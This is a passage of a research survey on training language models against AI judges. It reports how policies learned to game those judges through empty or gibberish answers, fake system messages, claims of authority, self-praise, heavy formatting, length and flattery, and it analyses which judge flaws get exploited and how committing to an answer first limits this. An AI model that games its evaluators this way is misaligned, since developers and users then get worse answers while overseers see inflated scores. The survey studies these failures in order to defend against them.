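These limits hold only if accuracy does not fall. The accuracy of one of Wang's policies fell from 33% to 9%, which would raise the limit from 0.67 to 0.91.

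If a policy already gives good advice 95% of the time, a value judge can overstate the policy's quality only slightly. But the judge's developers would have to know that the figure was 95%, and they can't learn that from the judge's own pass rate.

### Where little or no hacking appeared

When the policy could reason in writing, the gap stayed between about 0.09 and 0.13. The judge had not become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the run shown in the table, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the policy wrote few wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the judge approved slightly fewer answers than were true.

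The choice of model mattered too. Llama-3.1-8B at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and self-training inflated its approval less. With Gemma-3-12B, approval rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs but not in the other two.

The largest gaps therefore come from a policy that Zhou deliberately handicapped. But a policy can also be inaccurate because its task is hard. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reasoning normally, wrote programs that passed hidden tests about 27% of the time. When the same model picked the program it judged best out of 16, its approval exceeded the true pass rate by 59 percentage points, up from 20 points for a single program. The selected programs passed only 29% of the time. Hard questions of value could similarly lead a capable policy to make many convincing errors.

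### Asking other judges

If the wrong answers exploited quirks of one model, a different model should reject them. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to judges it had never trained against. For one of the three runs, the table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65 | 91 |
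| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44 | 55 |

Requiring unanimity barely improved on the Llama judge alone, and the average across all three runs was even higher, at 65%. Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of these but only 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, three judges would all accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because they tend to accept the same ones, the figure is about 36%. If training teaches the policy to write only plausible errors, it rises to 73%. Under these assumptions, no voting rule helps unless an extra approval can count against an answer.

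However, correlation between the judges' errors explains only a small part of the failure. If the three judges' errors after training had been independent, they would still have unanimously accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with the actual 55%. Most of the failure occurred because each judge was easy to fool, and training against one of them made the answers more convincing to all three.

Using the three judges' unanimous verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge that had no part in the training also accepted far more wrong answers. Rentschler and Roberts likewise found that averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent the late collapse.

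Errors also coincide among more capable models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlated with those of another kind of automated judge, even for each vendor's more capable models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback as causes. But those correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common, because both would be wrong in the same direction each time.

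Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect AI systems that do safety research to make more correlated errors than humans do, because the systems share parameters, data and training methods. They also argue that training on reviewers' approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. When the reviewer is another copy of the policy, the two problems compound each other, and ten copies that approve the same draft about the estate provide little more evidence than one.

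### Giving the judge more time

A developer could instead have the same judge examine each answer repeatedly and average its scores. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, studied how far this helps when models choose among their own solutions. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, let q be the probability that the judge fails to score the correct one higher. They split it into

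q = q² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared bias, which reflects consistent mistakes, and the second is the variance, which reflects inconsistent verdicts. Averaging many scores usually brings a judge's 30% chance of misranking a pair close to zero, but it usually raises a 70% chance close to 100%.

Buvanesh and colleagues found that the variance kept falling as they spent more computation on judging, while the bias leveled off. They estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. In one mathematics problem, a solution wrongly assumed that three positive numbers were all greater than 1. When the model scored this solution on its own, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations. When it scored the solution alongside three others, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20. In one of these comparisons, the model questioned the assumption because a solution without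 it reached a different answer.

A much stronger model had the same limitation. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at each computer task, and its success rate leveled off about 9 percentage points below the share of tasks where at least one attempt was correct.

Replacing the judge helped more. When GPT-OSS-20B judged a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions, instead of the Qwen model judging its own, the share of misranked pairs fell from 17% to 7% in mathematics and from 23% to 13% in programming. But these judges only chose among finished solutions, and a policy in training could adapt to the new judge. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the gap still reached 0.40, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for Qwen models that judged themselves.

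### Whether models prefer their own outputs

A model might also judge its own work poorly because it favors it. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored nearly equally. They counted how often each of 20 models chose its own response whichever came first. They then subtracted how often the model chose a given response whichever came first when other models had written both.

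Eight models favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own responses 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, compared with 42%. Models that were better at telling good responses from bad were not reliably more neutral. Having the judge compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favored themselves. Since GPT-5 and Gemini decided which responses were equally good, a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would also look biased.

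Self-preference may matter less in self-training than it seems to, because all the candidate answers come from the same model. If the judge adds the same bonus to each, their ranking doesn't change. But if the judge prefers a feature that some answers have more of than others, such as a particular phrase or layout, training can amplify that feature. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that response style influences self-preference.

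### Committing to an answer first

The judge approved nine in ten of the trained policy's wrong answers, even though it could solve most of the problems itself. Zhou first told it to solve the problems itself and reject any answer it was unsure about, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the smaller test set. The proposed solution seems to have influenced the judge's own working, an effect known as anchoring.

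Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The judge could see the policy's solution throughout. The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. Hiding the solution until the judge had written its own answer worked about equally well.

A short argument explains why this limits the damage:

1. Suppose the policy's answer is wrong.
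2. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same.
3. In that case the judge's answer is wrong too.
4. The judge therefore accepts wrong answers no more often than it gets those problems wrong itself.

If s is the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong, then

FPR ≤ 1 − s.

With s = 0.93, the limit is 0.07. The measured rate was even lower because the judge and the policy rarely made the same mistake. Independence matters because s is the judge's accuracy when it works alone. If the policy's solution misleads the judge, the judge's accuracy may be much lower and the limit weaker. The rate of 0.719 was about ten times the limit, so Zhou concludes that the judge had not worked independently.

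The method also prevented exploitation in training. As judge, the model solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and rewarded only matching answers. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, however, so the policy learned little from the new reward.

Committing first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In the programming task, it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23, but slightly increased the gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The false-positive rate also stays well below the limit only if the policy and the judge make different mistakes. In the main experiment, they worked very differently because the policy answered with its reasoning mode off. If both copies of the model reasoned at length, they would probably make the same mistake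 more often.

### Questions with no single answer to commit to

Zhou's method needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work. Parts of the estate advice have such an answer. Before reading the draft, the judge can work out what each child would receive after the mortgage, or look up whether the law gives any credit for nursing a parent. A rule invented in the draft would then have to match the judge's finding to pass.

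The recommendation itself is harder. The judge could decide in advance that the child who did the nursing should receive 60%, and accept any draft with a figure between 55% and 65%. The limit would still apply, but 1 − s would now be the rate at which the judge's own opinions would not be approved on ideal reflection. Nobody has measured that rate. A policy built from the same model would probably share many of the judge's opinions, including the mistaken ones.

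Committing first also works by preventing the draft from changing the judge's answer. In arithmetic this does little harm, because a wrong solution contains no good reason to change a correct answer. On a question of value, a draft might contain an argument that the judge had not considered and that people would accept on reflection. A judge that must keep its first answer would reject that draft, and training would teach the policy to repeat the judge's first answers. The judge would also lose any advantage it had from being better at recognizing good advice than at producing it.

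Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a list of criteria instead of an answer. For the estate, the list might include the years of nursing, the income that child gave up, the mortgage and the parent's stated wishes. A draft then couldn't persuade the judge that some irrelevant point decides the matter, and the judge would notice if the draft left out the mortgage. But the judge would still have to read the draft to decide whether it weighs the nursing fairly, and the policy could still learn to write a convincing paragraph on each item. The judge could add good arguments it finds in drafts to its list, but a policy could then try to get bad ones added too.

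## Which of a judge's flaws a policy finds

A flaw in a judge does harm only if the policy writes something that triggers it. Suppose a judge gives top marks to any estate advice written as a sonnet. A policy that never writes sonnets gets no reward from this flaw. But if the judge sometimes accepts invented inheritance rules, and the policy cites one in 5% of its drafts, training starts to reward invented rules almost at once.

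In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in mathematics against two related judges, both of which saw the correct answers. One was a general model, and the other was the same model after further training in checking answers, which had made it more accurate. After about 450 steps, the policy learned to fool the more accurate judge with single symbols and long stretches of gibberish. It never fooled the original this way, even though the original accepted more than a fifth of such answers when the researchers submitted them directly. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original.

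### Counting the rewards a flaw can earn

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They call it exposure, the number of rewards a flawed pattern can expect to earn per training step at the start of training:

exposure = N · p · FPR,

where N is the number of responses the policy writes per step, p is the share of them that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. In their experiments N was 256. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1.

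The study covered 14 patterns, including lone symbols, gibberish and bare assertions that the answer is correct, none of which contains a solution. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 responses to the candidate problems. Even a judge that accepted every such response would have rewarded one about once every 36 steps.

Lyu and colleagues therefore had to plant the patterns in the policy before reinforcement learning. They trained it briefly on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages, so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage. This changed how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

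Something similar can happen by accident when developers train one model on another's outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 1.2% of these outputs contained cheating, and two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. But the 14 patterns together made up about a quarter of Lyu and colleagues' examples, far more than a developer would overlook.

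The seven judges had between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters, and six were at least as large as the policy. All saw the correct answer. Lyu and colleagues used four of the judges to train each of the three versions of the policy on hard problems and, separately, on easy ones, which made 24 runs. They used the other three judges on hard problems only, which added nine runs. Three control runs used policies without planted patterns. They recorded every exposure score before training began.

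### What the policies exploited first

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the policy wrote most often came first in only two. In five runs, the first pattern exploited was neither of these.

These 12 runs share only three starting policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with new starting policies and planted just two patterns in each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the policy wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows two of these runs.

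| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Accepted by judge | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Exploited first |
| A | Explanation without content | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Not first |
| B | Explanation without content | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Exploited first |
| B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Not first |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. According to the curve Lyu and colleagues fitted to the main runs, exploitation begins at about step 140 with an exposure of 2 and at about step 70 with an exposure of 4. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of a main run.

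The judge's false-positive rate on each pattern would alone have predicted fairly well which patterns the policy exploited. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one 94% of the time, and a higher exposure 97% of the time. But the largest dose was only about 13 times the smallest. In ordinary training, some patterns are probably thousands of times as common as others, so how often the policy produces each pattern should matter much more.

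### A more accurate judge that failed more often

Lyu and colleagues included both related judges from the earlier puzzle. The table shows the first four judges' accuracy on an even mix of the policy's right and wrong answers, and how many of their three runs on hard problems led to exploitation.

| Judge | Accuracy | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5B | 0.985 | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5B (further trained) | 0.979 | 3 of 3 |
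| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 0.967 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B (original) | 0.933 | 1 of 3 |

The further-trained judge was again more accurate than the original and again failed more often, this time against identical starting policies. It accepted two of the most dangerous patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The accuracy test could not detect this because ordinary answers almost never contain these patterns. The policy exploited the original judge in only one run, the only run in which a pattern's exposure to that judge exceeded 1.92. The original therefore seems to have resisted exploitation in the earlier experiment because the policy rarely wrote patterns that this judge would have accepted.

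xVerify, the smallest of the four judges, was the only one that never failed. It gives only a verdict, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a trick has more to influence when a judge writes out its reasoning. Omitting the reasoning is unlikely to protect judges in general, since every judge that did not reason failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments on open-ended instructions. xVerify also has the easier job of comparing two answers, which a value judge cannot do.

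### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, no pattern led to exploitation, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

The likely reason is that GRPO scores each response relative to the others for the same problem. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight responses, each accepted response receives an advantage of

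√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

which determines how strongly training reinforces it. If the judge accepts only one response, its advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. Few honest attempts succeed on a hard problem, so an accepted exploit stands out. Early in training, an accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

Rejected exploits count too, because their advantage is negative. Averaged over both cases, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

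(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 20% of all responses, the pattern's average advantage is about +1 and the pattern spreads. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 65%, the average advantage is slightly below zero and training gradually removes the pattern. Training can therefore discourage an exploit that the judge accepts more than half the time, provided the judge accepts the policy's other answers to the same question more often.

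The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But Gupta and Joshi report a similar tendency in policies that can tamper with their own checkers, which succeed most easily when honest rewards are scarce. *SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 training runs on coding tasks and finds that ordering the tasks from easy to hard makes exploitation worse. It also finds that when exploitation starts depends on the training settings and chance as well as on the policy's initial tendency to cheat. Exploitation starts sooner when the policy writes more responses to each prompt, as one would expect if each response is another chance to earn a reward.

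The same arithmetic limits what exposure can predict. Once most responses to a problem show the winning pattern, q is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still spread. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern later replaced the winner in this way. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had won before, but the policy exploited another one instead, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

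### Biases that policies find early, late or never

A value judge is more likely to overrate some feature of ordinary prose than to overrate a lone symbol. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such preferences into a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their system, CHERRL, a 27-billion-parameter model scores each answer's quality from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria, then checks for one chosen feature and adds 0.5 if it is present. The 4-billion-parameter policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

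The four features tested were praise of the answer itself, friendly closing phrases, particular words and a rigid three-part layout. The policy's task was either to follow written instructions or to answer medical questions.

| Task | Favored feature | Step when exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
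| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Friendly closing | Never | – |
| Medical | Three-part layout | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature appeared more often in poor answers. Wang and colleagues argue that policies find a bias sooner when the feature accompanies good answers, because training reinforces the two together. None of the ratios is far above 1, so the table better supports the claim that a feature takes longer to find when it accompanies poor answers, because the bonus has to make up for their lower quality. Self-praise, which also appears in real AI-feedback training,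 fits this description.

The odds ratio leaves out how often the policy initially wrote each feature. Wang and colleagues think the policy never found two of the biases because the features involved are rare, as few people end a reply to a formatting instruction with good wishes. They expect that much longer training might have uncovered both. A larger bonus also sped up discovery. For the bias toward particular words in medical answers, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

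Once the policy found them, most features spread fast. The favored words went from 20% to 60% of high-scoring medical answers in 18 steps, but the three-part layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The policy seems to have lacked the skill to produce the layout reliably, because when Wang and colleagues asked for each feature directly, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A more capable policy would probably have exploited the judge's bias toward the layout much faster.

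Exploitation could leave a policy worse than it was before training. On a medical benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### Large judges that accept empty answers

The judge in CHERRL was nearly seven times as large as the policy, but the researchers had supplied its bias, so the experiment cannot show whether more capable judges have fewer flaws of their own. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that more capable judges do not always have fewer flaws. They started from a failed training run in which a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that could see the correct answers. By the end, 94% of the policy's responses were the same two-word heading with nothing after it, and the judge marked about 90%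 of all its responses correct.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty answers, consisting of punctuation, blank space or opening phrases, on five sets of questions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 66.8% of them on average, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 12.6%. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models best combined accuracy and robustness. The 72-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one on a standard test of judging, at 94% against 89%, so that test would not have revealed its weakness.

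The largest judges may accept empty answers because they solve the problem themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of with the policy's response. Removing the question from the prompt, which prevents this, cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance of empty answers on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, acceptance fell only from 62% to 50%, so the explanation is at best partial.

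Huang and colleagues found that the same 72-billion-parameter model accepted only 1.2% of their trick answers on average, and that larger judges were generally harder to fool. Their prompt may also explain this apparent contradiction, because it left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. A value judge needs the question, but it has no correct answer to confuse with its own, so it may not fail in this way.

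Developers can train such flaws away once they know about them. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, labeled as wrong answers, to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar repair that prevented collapse during training. Another search still found new strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

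### More capable policies and more capable judges

If a more capable judge accepts a pattern a tenth as often, the pattern's exposure also falls to a tenth. Some newer models almost never accept the known patterns. Lyu and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model that accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. They did not train against it because no pattern's exposure would have reached even 0.17. But a single remaining flaw can be enough to make a judge exploitable. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model rejected nearly everything except one pattern, which it accepted 85% of the time.

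A more capable policy can write a wider range of patterns, including difficult ones such as the three-part layout. If it writes a pattern ten times as often but the judge accepts that pattern a tenth as often, the exposure is unchanged. A more capable policy also gives more good answers, which raises q and makes each exploit worth less, though q falls again if developers respond by moving to harder tasks. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, since Lyu and colleagues trained only one small policy. Equal capability does not determine either the exposure or q, so a developer cannot tell from it alone whether the policy can find a flaw.

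The low natural rates in mathematics are little reassurance about value judges, because policies sound confident and misremember laws without special training. Suppose one draft in ten cites an invented inheritance rule and the judge approves a fifth of those drafts. With 256 drafts per step, the exposure is 5.1 approved drafts per step, well above the level at which exploitation began in mathematics. Training will still discourage invented rules if the judge approves 60% of the other drafts on the same question, but it will encourage them if the question is so difficult that the judge approves only 10% of the others. The danger is therefore greatest on questions where honest advice is rarely approved, perhaps because being honest means admitting that no division of the estate will satisfy both children.

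Developers could estimate some of these numbers without an answer key. They could insert an invented rule into drafts that people have already approved after careful thought, count how often the judge still approves the altered drafts, and check how often the policy invents rules unprompted. This works only for flaws that somebody has thought to look for.

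## Length, confidence and flattery in AI-feedback training

In the CHERRL experiments, researchers built a preference for self-praise and friendly closings into the judge. Judges in ordinary training have unintended preferences, and developers have described how their policies exploited them. Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, cite six such reports, on behaviors including length, self-praise and a flattering tone. Such reports lack experimental controls, but many concern open-ended writing, which is closer to a value judge's work than arithmetic is.

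### Early constitutional training

Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced constitutional training in *Constitutional AI*. They had a language model read a conversation and two possible replies, then pick the less harmful reply according to a written principle. They trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these choices and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then trained the policy against it. In the largest runs, the model that made the choices and the policy each had 52 billion parameters.

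Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful than policies trained only on human ratings. With too much training, however, its replies to harmful questions became harsh, and most of its replies included the same comforting phrases. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the policy's reply condemned the idea, then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. Such a sentence might suit someone in distress, and a judge that sees one conversation at a time cannot detect how often the policy uses it.

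Bai and colleagues found the problem by reading outputs, and judged their remedies the same way. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, and drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. They also limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which helped. Without the limit, a judge that reasoned before choosing gave its choice a probability close to 1, and policies trained on these labels learned to write more extreme responses. A reward model of this kind usually learns a score difference equal to the log-odds of the preference, which is 4.6 for a probability of 99% but only 0.4 for 60%. The limit therefore doesn't change which reply the judge prefers, but it greatly reduces the policy's reward for producing that reply.

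### Length and formatting

AI judges favor long answers. Zheng and colleagues described this and other biases in 2023, and Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models favor longer responses too, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recounts. Other work from 2024 found that fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges. Length bias is easy to exploit because a policy can lengthen an answer on any subject. Responses more than doubled in length in the self-rewarding experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

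Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as policy and judge. The policy wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. The judge scored how close its meaning was to the line a person had actually written, and how much of that line's information it included. With training, the total score, out of 2, rose to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the policy could reason first. People then chose between the models' lines and the real ones without knowing which was which. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons, and the trained policies won none.

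The trained policies wrote implausibly long speeches full of reassurance, repeated what the other speaker had just said, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Each of these presumably made some part of the reply more likely to match the real line. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a length-based reward, but the policies learned others.

In that case the judge was no stronger than the policy. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a failure in which the judge was much stronger. Su trained each of four models on four mixtures of rewards. One of the rewards came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to factual questions from HotpotQA with the correct answers. In the run that trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on this reward alone, GPT-4o suddenly began accepting far more of the model's answers around step 400. On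 SimpleQA, a set of factual questions used only for testing, the share it accepted rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps.

The sudden jump looked suspicious, so Su searched the final model's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions for the correct answer or its main words. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of these answers, but only 6.7% contained the correct one, slightly fewer than before training. Su does not explain why the 31.3% acceptance rate was well below the earlier peak. The policy had learned to write headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 55% of its answers had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in any other run. GPT-4o graded the answers five times and accepted nearly the same share each time, so repeated grading would not have exposed the problem.

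To test whether formatting alone could change the judge's grades, Su had GPT-4o and then GPT-5 add headings and bullets to the models' answers without changing their content. GPT-4o then regraded the answers. The table gives percentages of SimpleQA answers.

| Policy | Contained the correct answer | Accepted | Accepted after GPT-4o reformatted | Accepted after GPT-5 reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
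| Untrained | 8.0 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 6.7 | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | 10.0 | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |

Formatting seems to have at least tripled the acceptance of ordinary answers. But Su does not report how many of the reformatted answers were correct. GPT-4o and GPT-5 store far more facts than a 4-billion-parameter model, and may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. That might be why GPT-5's versions of the ordinary answers did better than GPT-4o's.

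GPT-4o accepted these answers with the correct ones in front of it, an advantage that a value judge lacks.

Long answers can also score well when the judge makes few mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical questions, with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B checking each answer against a list of criteria. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained policy with the untrained one. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they applied the criteria, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole, without criteria. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

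About 90% of the weight in such lists went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to faults it should avoid. The paper's evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is correlational, but the mechanism is plausible. A list for the estate might give points for mentioning the nursing, the mortgage and the parent's wishes, but whoever wrote it would be unlikely to think of penalizing three paragraphs on another country's tax law.

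*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline in clinical consultations, at two model sizes and in every run. Two judges from different model families, given no criteria, both preferred the untrained policy's answers, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. Scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge also declined, but by less, presumably because related judges share some errors.

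### Confidence and self-praise

A policy can also raise its score by writing that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), Qwen3-32B graded answers to scientific questions against lists of criteria. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of one policy's answers for mentioning the criteria or including assurances about the answer's correctness, structure or length. The policy increasingly got high scores for these claims without supplying the content the criteria required.

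The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone. The policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so flagged answers lost about 0.57 on average. The judge could evidently detect missing content when instructed to check for it. However, the instruction may have caused some of the drop by making the judge stricter in general, and the researchers did not regrade the answers that made no such claims.

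This policy had first learned by imitating answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the criteria. Another policy had instead learned from a teacher's guidance on answers the policy itself wrote, and only 1.7% of its answers were flagged at the same stage. The difference fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy tends to exploit flaws that its early outputs already trigger.

Moonshot AI wrote rules against flattery and self-praise when it trained Kimi K2, a large open model released in 2025. On tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing, the model acted as its own judge, comparing pairs of its responses against written rules. To prevent reward hacking, one rule forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and another forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good or how well it meets the request. For tasks with explicit instructions,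 Moonshot added a separate check for false claims of having followed them.

Moonshot published no figures on how often the model did these things, so the rules show only that its developers had seen such behavior or expected it. They also kept updating the judge during training on tasks with checkable answers, hoping this would improve its more subjective judgments too.

The rules also penalize disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and call for one clear answer when the user wants a choice made. Moonshot acknowledged that the judge may therefore favor confident answers to questions that are really ambiguous. A rule that keeps claims of fairness and thoroughness out of a draft about the estate could also keep out an admission that the law in the user's country is unclear. If people would, on reflection, want to know this, the rule makes the judge worse at the task the rule was meant to protect.

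Rewriting a model's instructions can exploit a judge's bias toward certain phrases, even when the model's parameters stay fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise a judge's scores. All the models came from one family, in two tiers of capability. In one task, an agent looked for contract clauses that broke company policy, and the judge compared its explanations with a human reviewer's. The rewritten instructions required the agent to begin every explanation with a set passage full of terms that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding clauses that broke policy.

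Most of Wahi's test suites had fewer than 20 cases, so these percentages are rough. The runs typically lasted only about five rounds, compared with hundreds of training steps in the other examples. A language model that reads the results can infer what a judge rewards, so it may need much less search than a training algorithm that receives only scores.

### Flattery and taste

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines sycophancy in a judge as a tendency to prefer answers that agree with or flatter the user, whether or not they are true. Its benchmark uses 500 pairs of answers for each of several biases, with the better answer labeled, and alters them to bring out the bias. Except when testing for length bias, it uses only pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one. Otherwise, a preference for long answers might look like a preference for flattery. An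 earlier benchmark of six biases, cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons.

Tests like these show which replies a judge rates higher, but not whether a policy trained on its feedback will learn to produce them. Gandhi and colleagues' policies did learn something close to flattery, filling their replies with affirmations and excessive politeness.

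Taste is even harder to check. In an informal experiment posted online, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote jokes and GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, scored them. When GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, the Qwen3 model kept repeating well-known ones. When the experimenters gave GPT-4.1 a more detailed scoring guide that also rewarded originality, the Qwen3 model switched to absurd stories and added "bonus" jokes at the end, which raised its scores. In a third version, GPT-4.1 rated humor again but took originality into account, and the Qwen3 model wrote jokes about timeshares in hell and people being scammed by the devil. GPT-4.1 gave the best of these 9 out of 10, but the experimenters did not find them funny.

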